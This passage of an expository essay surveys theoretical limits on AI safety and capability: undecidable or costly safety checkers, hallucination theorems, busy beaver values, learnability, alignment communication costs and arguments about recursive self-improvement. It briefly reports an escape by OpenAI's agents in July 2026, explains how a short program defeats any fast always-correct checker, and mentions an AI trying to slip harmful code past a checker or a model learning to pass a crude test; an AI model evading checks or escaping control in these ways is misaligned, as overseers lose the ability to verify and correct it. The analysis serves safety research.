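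Accuracy here means making no errors. If A were allowed even one mistake, it could call G well-behaved and be wrong only about G. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that always finish and give probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system must abstain on it.

The human proof that G halts relies on trusting A to be accurate. Without that assumption, people can prove only that G halts if A is accurate, and nothing prevents A from proving this too. But A can't drop the "if" and call G well-behaved, because G reacts to that output. People get further than A because they assume A is accurate, and if that assumption is false, their conclusion may be too. A second AI system that made the same assumption could solve G just as well. Alice would fail in the same way as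 A on a program that loops if she calls it well-behaved and halts otherwise. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the claim of the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that humans have mathematical insights no machine can have.

The definition of human-level reasoning is the most demanding of the three. A system that settled every open problem in mathematics but had to answer "don't know" about G would not meet it. Almost no individual person would meet it either, since other people have solved problems that he or she can't. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

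Their theorem also covers checking programs for harm, as long as A always finishes and does no harm itself. An accurate, trusted safety checker must then fail to clear at least one program that its users can prove harmless. This seems a minor drawback in a checker that never makes a mistake.

Unlike the containment theorem, this theorem has a version for limited computation. For any number of steps T, there is a program that we can prove, in a short proof that relies on trusting A, doesn't halt within T steps. A must answer "don't know" about this program unless A itself runs for almost T steps. Since T can exceed any limit on computation, the conclusion depends on the three definitions and not on ignoring such limits.

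### Unavoidable errors in language models

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) aim to prove that language models will always make things up. They treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every string of text, and suppose that a function f gives the one correct answer to each string. They count a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one string.

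Their first theorem is that for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable f on which every model in the list hallucinates. The proof constructs f from the models' own answers. With three models and three questions, it might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | yes |
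| Correct answer, f | no | yes | no |

For each model n in the list, the correct answer to question n is the opposite of the model's answer, so every model is wrong at least once. Different stages of training count as separate models.

The second theorem shows that each model makes infinitely many errors. Its proof defines the correct answer to question i as something that none of the models from 0 to i gave, so model 2, for example, is wrong about question 2 and every question after it. The third theorem applies the same argument to any single computable model.

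The proof constructs the correct answers, f, from the models' outputs. Facts such as the capital of France don't depend on what a language model outputs, and Xu and colleagues do not show that the questions people ask resemble f. Their definition also counts every mismatch with f as a hallucination. "I don't know" is therefore a hallucination unless f gives exactly that answer, so the theorem does not distinguish invented facts from admissions of ignorance.

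Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the negative result and strengthen it. They allow each question to have several acceptable answers, and prove that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers under which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. However, this is an assignment under which no program can answer every question acceptably.

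They then prove that some training method can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes, whatever the acceptable answers are. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There is enough training data. Working out in advance how much is enough also requires a limit on how often long questions occur.

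The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 0 with probability ½, question 1 with probability ¼, question 2 with probability ⅛ and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 20 onwards is wrong about infinitely many questions, but users see an error less than once per million questions on average.

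The proof uses a program that memorises its training data and returns an empty string for any question it hasn't seen. With enough data, it has seen nearly every question that users are likely to ask, but the amount required is impractically large. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and a guarantee that covers questions of that length needs even more examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and show that, without further assumptions about language, no method could do much better. Their construction is not a practical method, but the theorem shows that when real models hallucinate too often, the cause is their data or algorithms, including limits on computation, and the diagonal argument does not explain it.

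A low average error rate is less reassuring against an attacker, who doesn't draw questions from the usual distribution and needs to find only one failure if failures exist on infinitely many inputs. A statistical argument that doesn't rely on the halting problem may also give reason to expect hallucinations. Xu and colleagues cite work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who derived a lower limit on how often a model with well-calibrated probabilities must hallucinate, even with perfect training data.

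### From "no universal checker" to "unsafe"

The undecidability theorems prove that no universal checker exists, but they do not prove that a particular system cannot be checked or that it is unsafe. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude in their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. This conclusion applies only to methods meant to work for every system, since a particular system may have a proof of safety.

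Some safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms. For example, a program could list every theorem of Peano arithmetic and do harm only if it reaches 1 = 2. If the Peano axioms are consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the program is harmless. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this cannot be proved from those axioms, though it can be proved from a stronger set.

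If ordinary arithmetic can prove neither that a program is safe nor that it is unsafe, then the program is safe. A program that breaks a rule such as "never open the safe" does so in some finite run, and a record of that run proves that the program is unsafe. Since there is no such proof in this case, the program never breaks the rule.

People who call an AI system uncheckable usually mean that nobody has the time, money or understanding to check it, rather than that its safety is formally undecidable. That may be true of many systems, whether they are safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita writes that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Showing that a system is unsafe takes evidence about that system, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

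## Problems that are solvable in principle but too costly

The containment theorem rules out a universal check for harmful programs, but only if programs may run forever with unlimited memory. Real AI systems have finite memory, and their operators can stop them after an hour or a month. An exhaustive check is therefore possible in principle, and the problem is no longer undecidable. The remaining question is how much computation such a check would take, and whether a cleverer check could take less.

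### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues want developers to build AI systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network already stops on every input. It adds, multiplies and applies simple functions in a fixed number of layers, so the amount of work is known in advance. The same is true of any finite chain of such networks. If every input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. A program called the judge, which decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input, can check the network's output for each one, so it is decidable whether the network always satisfies the judge.

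Checking every possible input is impractical even when the inputs are small. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures. Melo and colleagues call this exhaustive check intractable and suggest two methods that need less computation. The first uses the fact that many networks are linear within each of a finite number of regions of the input space, so a checker can work region by region. The number of regions can still be huge.

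In the second method, the judge checks each output as the network produces it, rather than in advance, and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Every output that reaches the user then meets the judge's criteria, whatever the network computed. But the judge has to run on every output, and the default answers are less useful than real ones.

The guarantee depends on the judge, a program that captures what people want. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written this program, and they see writing it as the main practical difficulty. They also acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. The same filter could just as easily force a system to misbehave.

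A language model writes until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers limit the length of its output. Agents bring back the original problem because they run the model in an outer loop that may have no limit. The judge also evaluates one output at a time, so it could approve a thousand small bank transfers even if it would have rejected a single transfer of the same total.

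Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of rounds. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for experts to examine each one, and a running time of around 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second, so a useful limit would have to be far lower. A low limit rules out jobs that never end, such as guarding a computer network. Operators could restart the agent each time it stopped, but if it kept its memory, the restarts would amount to another outer loop.

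### One finite system or all of them

Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite systems have an undecidable problem of their own. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures, which in logic are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as computers and the links that connect them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure, so no program can decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

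For any Turing machine M, the proof uses a logical sentence φ that describes a complete written record of M halting. The first line of the record shows the starting tape, each later line follows from the one before by M's rules, and M halts on some line. If M halts, this record is a finite structure in which φ is true, and if M runs forever, φ is false in every finite structure. "Not φ" is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually list "not φ" for each machine that runs forever. Running the machines identifies those that halt, so the two procedures together would solve the halting problem.

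Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can check any one finite system. But he argues that a guarantee for a self-modifying AI must also cover whatever configuration the AI adopts next, and he treats this as checking all finite structures.

Most developers need much less than a guarantee for systems of every size. If an AI system can't leave a data centre of known size, it has only finitely many possible next configurations, because each must fit inside. A guarantee for systems of every size is often possible too. For example, a short proof by induction shows that every finite queue has a first person, even though some infinite orderings, such as the integers, have no first member. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every sentence, but it doesn't rule out a proof of the particular sentence that a developer cares about.

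Gumbau Mezquita's second reply is about how much computation it takes to check a single finite system. He argues that general specifications of alignment need a logical language in which checking is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP. He concludes that no verifier can be at once sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it settles every case) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time). He gives the example of chess, which is finite but too large for anyone to search to the end.

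This argument is better than the first, but it also goes too far. He asserts without proof that alignment needs such an expressive language, and a rule such as the drug pump's dose limit doesn't need one. His conclusion also assumes that P and PSPACE differ. Most complexity theorists believe they do, but that would rule out only polynomial-time methods, whereas he claims it rules out every method faster than exponential. Finally, hardness in this sense describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger. Chess on an 8-by-8 board has one fixed size, so the theory gives no figure for the computation needed to solve it, or to check a particular AI system.

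Many working verifiers give up completeness. Pérez-Acle cites the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which accepts certain small extension programs only when its verifier can prove them safe, and so rejects some that are harmless.

### What a time limit costs

In November 2026, Pérez-Acle worked out how much computation a verifier needs to settle every case. He counts a program as breaking the rule if it performs a forbidden action, such as opening a safe, within its first T steps. A verifier can always find out by running the program for T steps. He proved that no verifier can be right about every program and also be much faster than this on all of them.

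The proof is a standard one in complexity theory. It follows the time-hierarchy theorem of the 1960s, which established that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. Let D be a checker that always gives the right answer, and let d be a program that does the following:

1. Run D on d's own code, with the time limit T.
2. If D outputs "permitted", open the safe.
3. If D outputs "forbidden", stop.

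Suppose D finishes early enough for d to complete its next move before step T. Then d opens the safe in time if D's output was "permitted" and never opens it if the output was "forbidden", so D is wrong either way. An always-correct D must therefore take so long on d that d can't complete its next move before step T. On an ordinary model of a computer, this means D takes at least some fixed fraction of T steps.

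The program d is also short. It consists of D, a few instructions and the step limit T. Even a limit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps takes only 1,001 bits to write down. A checker therefore can't avoid the long computation by reading the code carefully.

The theorem also applies to machines with finite memory and no time limit. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so if it takes no new input, it must start repeating itself within 2ᵐ steps. If it hasn't opened the safe by then, it never will. Whether it opens the safe is therefore decidable, but for one kilobyte of memory 2ᵐ is about 10²⁴⁶⁶, and a checker that is always correct must take on the order of that many steps for at least one program. Pérez-Acle proves that the checker also needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. Melo and colleagues had informally made a similar point, that checking one computer takes a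 much bigger one, which then needs checking as well.

The theorem is only a minor obstacle for short tasks. If a script may run for one minute, an always-correct check takes about a minute in a sandbox. Ethereum, a network that runs programs submitted by strangers, limits the computation each transaction can use. The check becomes a serious burden when T is very large, when the program's behaviour depends on unforeseeable inputs, or when the sandbox is a poor copy of the real world. The operator also has to stop the program at step T, because the check doesn't cover later steps.

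Pérez-Acle built d for eight checkers and tried time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran d for the full limit was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time. One ran d for half the limit, and d opened the safe three steps after that point. Another only searched the code for the forbidden instruction. A checker that could answer "don't know" would not have been wrong about d, and the theorem doesn't apply to such checkers.

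### Two million random programs

A program like d exists only because someone wrote it to defeat a particular checker. To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle randomly generated 2.2 million programs for a very simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Excluding those whose behaviour he could not determine, about 1.6% broke the rule at some point. He then measured how many of these unsafe programs would pass a test that ran them for only a few steps.

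| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | none at 4 instructions, rising to 30.2% at 24 |
| 16 | up to 2.9% |
| 32 | up to 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in total |
| 128 or more | none |

Short tests work well here because random programs that break the rule usually do so early. At every program length, half of the unsafe programs had broken it by their sixth step, and the slowest program of any length took 123 steps.

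These programs were random, however, and Pérez-Acle warns against reading the figures as estimates of how deployed agents behave. Even in his sample, the share of unsafe programs that passed the 8-step test rose steadily with program length, and 24 instructions is very short for real software. People and AI systems also write code for a purpose, which often involves waiting. A backup script, for example, might delete old files after 30 days. It is also easy to add a delay deliberately. On Pérez-Acle's machine, a program that counts down from 63 before opening the safe opens it at step 129, just after the 128-step test ends.

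Longer tests didn't help with one of his other rules, which requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. The tests wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that complied, depending on program length, and the share stayed the same from 64 steps to 4,096. When Pérez-Acle examined more than 5,000 of the wrongly rejected programs, he found that every one published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds. Whenever a test stopped, one run had published more than the other, so the outputs looked different. The limit is singular for these programs, because every finite test rejects them even though they comply with the unlimited rule.

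### The fifth busy beaver number

No program can solve the halting problem for all machines, but people have solved it for every machine of certain small sizes. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. No program can compute S(n) for every n, but anyone who knows it for a particular n can find out whether any machine of that size halts from a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps.

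Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that S(5), the most steps a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take on a blank tape before halting, is 47,176,870. A laptop can run that many steps in about a second, so the halting problem for these machines on a blank tape is now easy. But to prove the value, they first had to determine whether each such machine halts.

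There are 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table of rules. Leaving out tables that differ only in the names of their states, or in rules the machine never uses, reduces this to 181,385,789 machines. The collaborators, most of them from outside academia, wrote a series of programs that each determined whether the machines in a large family halt. Nearly all of these programs look for an invariant that rules out halting, much as the proof for the drug pump rules out an overdose.

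None of these methods worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. The complete proof is also in Coq, and a computer can check it in about 45 minutes. In July 2026, volunteers finished translating it into Lean, most of it with the help of Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

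Allen Brady, who had found S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

The six-state case is still open. The same kind of reduction leaves roughly 33 billion machines, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 as undecided as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. BusyBeaverWiki reports that contributors solved 65 in August. The number solved rose further in September, and AI solvers accounted for much of that rise.

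Some of the remaining machines look much harder than the rest. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra halts if at any point the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has a similar rule and is notoriously difficult. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they know that Brady's prediction turned out to be wrong.

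Even if someone found S(6), it would be too large to use as a time limit. It exceeds a tower of powers, 10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on, more than eleven million levels high. One extra state takes the test from about a second on a laptop to far beyond what any physical computer could do.

Larger machines can encode well-known problems. One with 744 states halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so the proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 showed that the machine runs forever. Another, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that they cannot settle the value of S(748).

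A developer checking AI components could work as the collaborators did, using several partial methods and then individual proofs for the cases those methods can't settle. But each five-state machine has only ten rules, and determining which of these machines halt took hundreds of people two years, after decades of earlier work.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The arguments so far start with a theory that ignores limits on computing and then add one. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) include computing time from the start in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They aim to prove that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data, and conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

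The impossibility proof concerns an engineer in an almost ideal position. She can collect examples of situations paired with human behaviour, drawn from some distribution, and use any learning method she likes. She must find a program of limited length whose behaviour is appropriate noticeably more often than random behaviour would be. The result is more striking because this standard is so low.

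The proof uses a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. His problem is to decide, from examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, whether some short program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Hirahara proved that a fast method for this problem, even a randomised one, would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP.

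If the engineer had a fast learning method that always worked, she could apply it to Hirahara's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold. Otherwise, the second would. Her method would therefore quickly solve Hirahara's problem and, through it, every problem in NP, which most complexity theorists consider impossible.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects to the distribution that van Rooij and colleagues assume in their proof. The proof requires a learning method that works on Hirahara's examples, which encode hard puzzles, but an engineer needs one that works on examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues allow any distribution and do not prove that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the puzzles.

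If good ciphers exist, some short programs are practically impossible to learn from examples. Suppose each situation is a random number, and the right response is one bit of that number after encryption with a secret key. A short program that contains the key always gives the right response. But a learner who saw only examples and did much better than chance would have broken the cipher. This doesn't imply that English is impossible to learn, and children do learn it.

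The proof uses no information about people. It would work just as well with "human behaviour" replaced by "the correct labels for handwritten digits", and neural networks have been reading handwritten digits since the 1990s. Nobody knows the true distribution of human behaviour in advance, but a learner needs a method that works on that distribution, not on every possible one.

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to yield facts about the distribution. It would also have to account for the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning their tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Van Rooij and colleagues do show, under the usual assumption about NP, that no fast method can learn everything a short program can do, so any guarantee that a fast method will succeed has to rest on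 an assumption about the data.

### The cost of agreement

Aran Nayebi counts messages rather than computing steps in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025). He models alignment as an agreement among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for each objective lie within a distance ε of one another. For some objectives and starting beliefs, he proves, any procedure must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

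M · N² · log(1/ε).

This bound grows much faster with the number of agents than with precision. Halving ε adds only a fixed amount for each objective, while going from 2 to 200 agents multiplies the bound by 10,000. Faster computers don't help, because the bound applies even to agents with unlimited computing power, who still have to learn what the others believe.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people will have to agree on a smaller set of objectives. The formula only partly supports this. It grows polynomially, so agreement is impractical only when M or N is enormous. With one user, one AI system and a hundred objectives, M · N² is just 400. With eight billion people, N² alone is about 6 × 10¹⁹, but few proposals require every person on Earth to agree with every other. A developer who consults a representative panel of a thousand people has a much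 smaller problem, though the panel may leave out values that matter to others.

Nayebi's result about sampling is more directly relevant to practice. When an AI system can encounter a huge number of states and its overseers can check only a limited sample, the overseers will tend to miss rare states in which the system does great harm. If a harmful state comes up once in a million uses, 10,000 random checks have a 99% chance of missing it. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where failure would be most serious instead of spreading it evenly.

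### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Most of the hardness results above concern the worst case, and allowing approximate answers doesn't change that. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method for splitting a network into two groups can always cut more than about 87.9% as many links as the best possible split. On many ordinary networks, however, the standard method comes much closer than that to the best split.

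Applying a worst-case theorem to an AI system therefore requires evidence about which cases the system will meet. Sometimes an opponent chooses them, as when an AI system tries to get a harmful program past a checker. The opponent has limited computing time too, and the hardest cases may take a lot of it to find. In Pérez-Acle's construction they take little, because anyone with a copy of the checker can write the program that defeats it in a few hundred characters.

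## Information limits claimed for self-improvement

I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Sceptics reply that a program with no outside input can't put more information into its successor than it already contains, and some use Kolmogorov complexity to make the objection precise. Unlike hardness results, which limit what a program can do in a given time, this argument would limit self-improvement however long the program ran.

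### The log n bound

Suppose a program starts in a state s₀ and applies a fixed rule F over and over, so that s₁ = F(s₀), s₂ = F(s₁) and so on. The state can include the program's own code, so this covers programs that rewrite themselves. Anyone can then print sₙ with a program that does the following:

1. Print s₀, using its shortest description, which takes K(s₀) bits.
2. Reconstruct the rule F from its shortest description, which takes K(F) bits.
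3. Read the number n and apply F that many times.

The instructions that join these parts have a fixed length c. In binary, n takes about log₂ n bits. The program must also be able to tell where the number ends, and one crude way to arrange this is to write every digit twice and then add 01. The total gives an upper limit on the complexity of sₙ:

K(sₙ) ≤ K(s₀) + K(F) + 2 log₂ n + c.

For a billion steps, 2 log₂ n is about 60 bits, less than eight characters of code. After that many rewrites, a program could take up an enormous amount of storage, but its shortest description would still be hardly longer than that of the original program and rule.

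The bound assumes that the program receives nothing from outside. If it receives data, the complexity of that data is added to the limit. A source of random bits also raises the limit. A program that stores a million coin flips almost certainly gains about a million bits of complexity without getting better at any task.

### From complexity to intelligence

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list on advanced AI for a simulation of agents that make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms because they rely on an outside test to select among random changes. He also ruled out agents that receive outside information about how to improve. Three months later, in the thread *A model of RSI*, he announced a self-improving program of his own, which he called "rather trivial". One respondent objected that a program that rewrites itself is an illusion,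 since there is no real difference between program and data.

Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes Mahoney's theory of self-improving programs. Mahoney defined an improving sequence as an infinite series of programs, each better than the last at reaching a given goal within a time limit. He proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy infers that self-improving systems are possible in theory but could gain very little knowledge in practice.

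This inference fails because whether one program improves on another depends on how well it reaches G in the time allowed, and the bound involves neither G nor time. Suppose the goal is to print as large a number as possible, and each program writes a copy of itself that prints a number one higher. Every program improves on the one before it, although the complexity of the nth is only of order log n. These programs are not intelligent, but they show that improvement can continue forever while complexity grows this slowly.

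Yampolskiy also argues that many real problems are computationally infeasible, so an AI that reached human level would be unlikely to go much higher. But infeasibility gives no reason to think the limit is at human level. No computer can search chess exhaustively, yet one beat the world champion in 1997.

A Twitter user, @atroyn, spelled out the missing step from complexity to intelligence. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

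1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world.
2. A program that predicts more of the world, more accurately, must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A program cannot output a program more complex than itself.
4. Therefore no program can output one more intelligent than itself.

Step 3 is true up to a small constant, but step 2 is false. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. The second is simpler and more accurate. The post similarly argues that a short program can specify an ideal reasoner with the universal prior, while a bad reasoner may need a very long description because each of its mistakes takes bits to specify.

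On a more charitable reading, the first program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does, so any better predictor must be longer and step 2 holds. But people write AI systems with no such guarantee, and they generally couldn't tell if they had found the shortest program, because K is uncomputable.

Another commenter points to a theorem that does limit simple programs. Under this theorem, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. The diagonal argument that rules out a fast way to compute the speed prior also applies here. Any deterministic predictor gets every bit wrong on the sequence built by reversing each of its guesses, and that sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Rewriting the predictor without outside input can't remove this weakness, because the new version is also barely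 more complex than the original. However, as with the checkers that Pérez-Acle defeated, the predictor fails on a case that someone constructs from its program, which is little evidence of how it will perform on the sequences it ordinarily receives.

### AlphaZero as a test case

A comment on the same post tests the whole approach on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has essentially the same complexity after one game as after 10²⁰ games, because the source code differs only in the number of games to play, and 10²⁰ takes 67 bits to write down.

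In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave their program, AlphaZero, no knowledge of each game except its rules. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result. AlphaZero uses these outputs to guide a search through possible continuations, then chooses a move based on the search. When a game ends, the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

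The networks started with random numbers. Training for each game took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
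| Match after training | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish | won 91.2% of games against Elmo | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, even when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It examined 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so training had evidently put something valuable into AlphaZero's network.

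By the log n bound, very little information went into the chess network. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes. If the training code and all the software it relies on come to ten megabytes, and the random seed to 64 bits, the network's complexity can't exceed about ten megabytes however long the training lasts, even though the network contains tens of millions of numbers. The number of training steps, 700,000, takes 20 bits to write, so the limit on the network's complexity rose by a few dozen bits at most between the first step and the last, while the network's play went from random to superhuman.

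The seed may not fully determine the network, because thousands of chips work in parallel and small differences in timing could change the order in which games reach the training process. But Silver and colleagues found similar performance in all their independent runs, so the program's strength didn't come from these differences. The same algorithm could also run on one machine in a fixed order, which would be far slower but exactly repeatable.

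Complexity is a poor measure of chess ability. A program that lists every position is much shorter than AlphaZero's network and would play perfectly, but it would take impractically long to choose a move.

The argument against self-improvement assumes that a system that gains almost no complexity also gains almost no ability, and AlphaZero is a counterexample. However, AlphaZero doesn't do everything people mean by self-improvement, since its programmers chose the goal and its training method stayed the same throughout. It might not count as self-improvement at all under the conditions Mahoney set in 2008.

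### Training on one's own output

Claude Shannon's information theory supplies a second argument. The mutual information I(M; X) is the average number of bits that X reveals about M. If someone computes Y from X, with no other access to M, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X).

Processing data cannot add information about its source, a result known as the data-processing inequality. For example, if a smudged photocopy shows only five digits of an eight-digit number, copying or sharpening the photocopy cannot reveal the other three without other information about the number.

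Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, applies the inequality to models that learn from text they have generated. Let P be the distribution of real data and Qₜ the distribution of the model's output in round t. The next model learns from the mixture

αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ,

where αₜ is the share of outside signal. Zenil defines this signal broadly. It includes fresh data, feedback from an environment, results from a simulator and outputs that an external verifier has approved.

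Without outside signal, a model trained on generated text tends to lose rare cases. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts a model writes, and its successor learns from 1,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that none contains the fact. If the successor reproduces its training data closely, it gives the fact a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Zenil cites earlier experiments in which language and image models lost the rarest cases first.

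Errors can also accumulate. Suppose every round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to some average of the model's output. After 100 rounds without outside data, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 10. If a tenth of the data in each round is real, the standard deviation levels off at about 2.3, because the real data move the average back toward its true value each round.

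Zenil concludes that these results count against predictions of a "Singularity", an explosive rise in machine intelligence. He takes these predictions to assume that AI systems will need less and less outside input, so that αₜ approaches zero. This reading confuses independence from people with independence from the world. An AI system that runs its own code, operates a laboratory or submits proofs to a checker may need no human help, but it still receives outside signal by Zenil's definition.

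A shrinking share of outside data doesn't always cause collapse either. In the idealised case where each model matches its training mixture exactly, the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − αₜ in round t, where αₜ is the share of outside data in that round. If that share is ½ in the first round, ⅓ in the second, ¼ in the third and so on, it approaches zero, yet only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds. Collapse also requires errors from limited samples or limited models, as in the two examples above.

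Zenil accepts that his theorems don't cover AlphaZero, because the rules of the game provide an external check on its play. He doubts that language and open-ended reasoning have an equally reliable check. If the check is another learned model, it can degrade in the same way, and if it is a crude test, the model may learn to pass it without getting better at the task. This is a reasonable worry about training that relies on one model grading another. But an imperfect check can still help. Software tests, for example, miss some bugs but still give evidence of whether the code works.

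AlphaZero doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. The rules of chess already determine the best moves in every position, so finding those moves gives a player no information beyond the rules. Because the inequality limits only what a system can find out about unknown facts, it doesn't restrict working out the consequences of known ones. The assumption of logical omniscience treats that work as already done.

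Zenil recommends combining neural networks with a search for short programs that could have generated the data. Such methods may generalise better, but the inequality is not a reason to prefer them, because it applies to every way of processing the same data.

### Epiplexity

If neither Shannon's theory nor Kolmogorov's captures what AlphaZero learned, a better measure would be useful. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Their alternative separates the patterns that an observer with limited computing power can learn from what looks random to that observer.

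Let X be a random string of n bits. Consider every program P that can, within T(n) steps, compute the probability it assigns to any given string and also generate strings with those probabilities. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. A string to which the program gives a probability of ⅛, for example, takes three bits. Finzi and colleagues then define

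- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, the amount of structure;
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the amount of apparent randomness.

A million coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign equal probabilities to all outcomes. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either.

A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin flips, except with a negligible advantage. Anyone with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, an n-bit output has a time-bounded entropy above n − 2 − nε, where ε is the negligible advantage. To these observers,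 a deterministic program has turned 256 bits of randomness into nearly a million. Levin's Kt includes running time but doesn't capture this increase, because it counts the short time needed to run the generator from a known seed and not the long time needed to find the seed.

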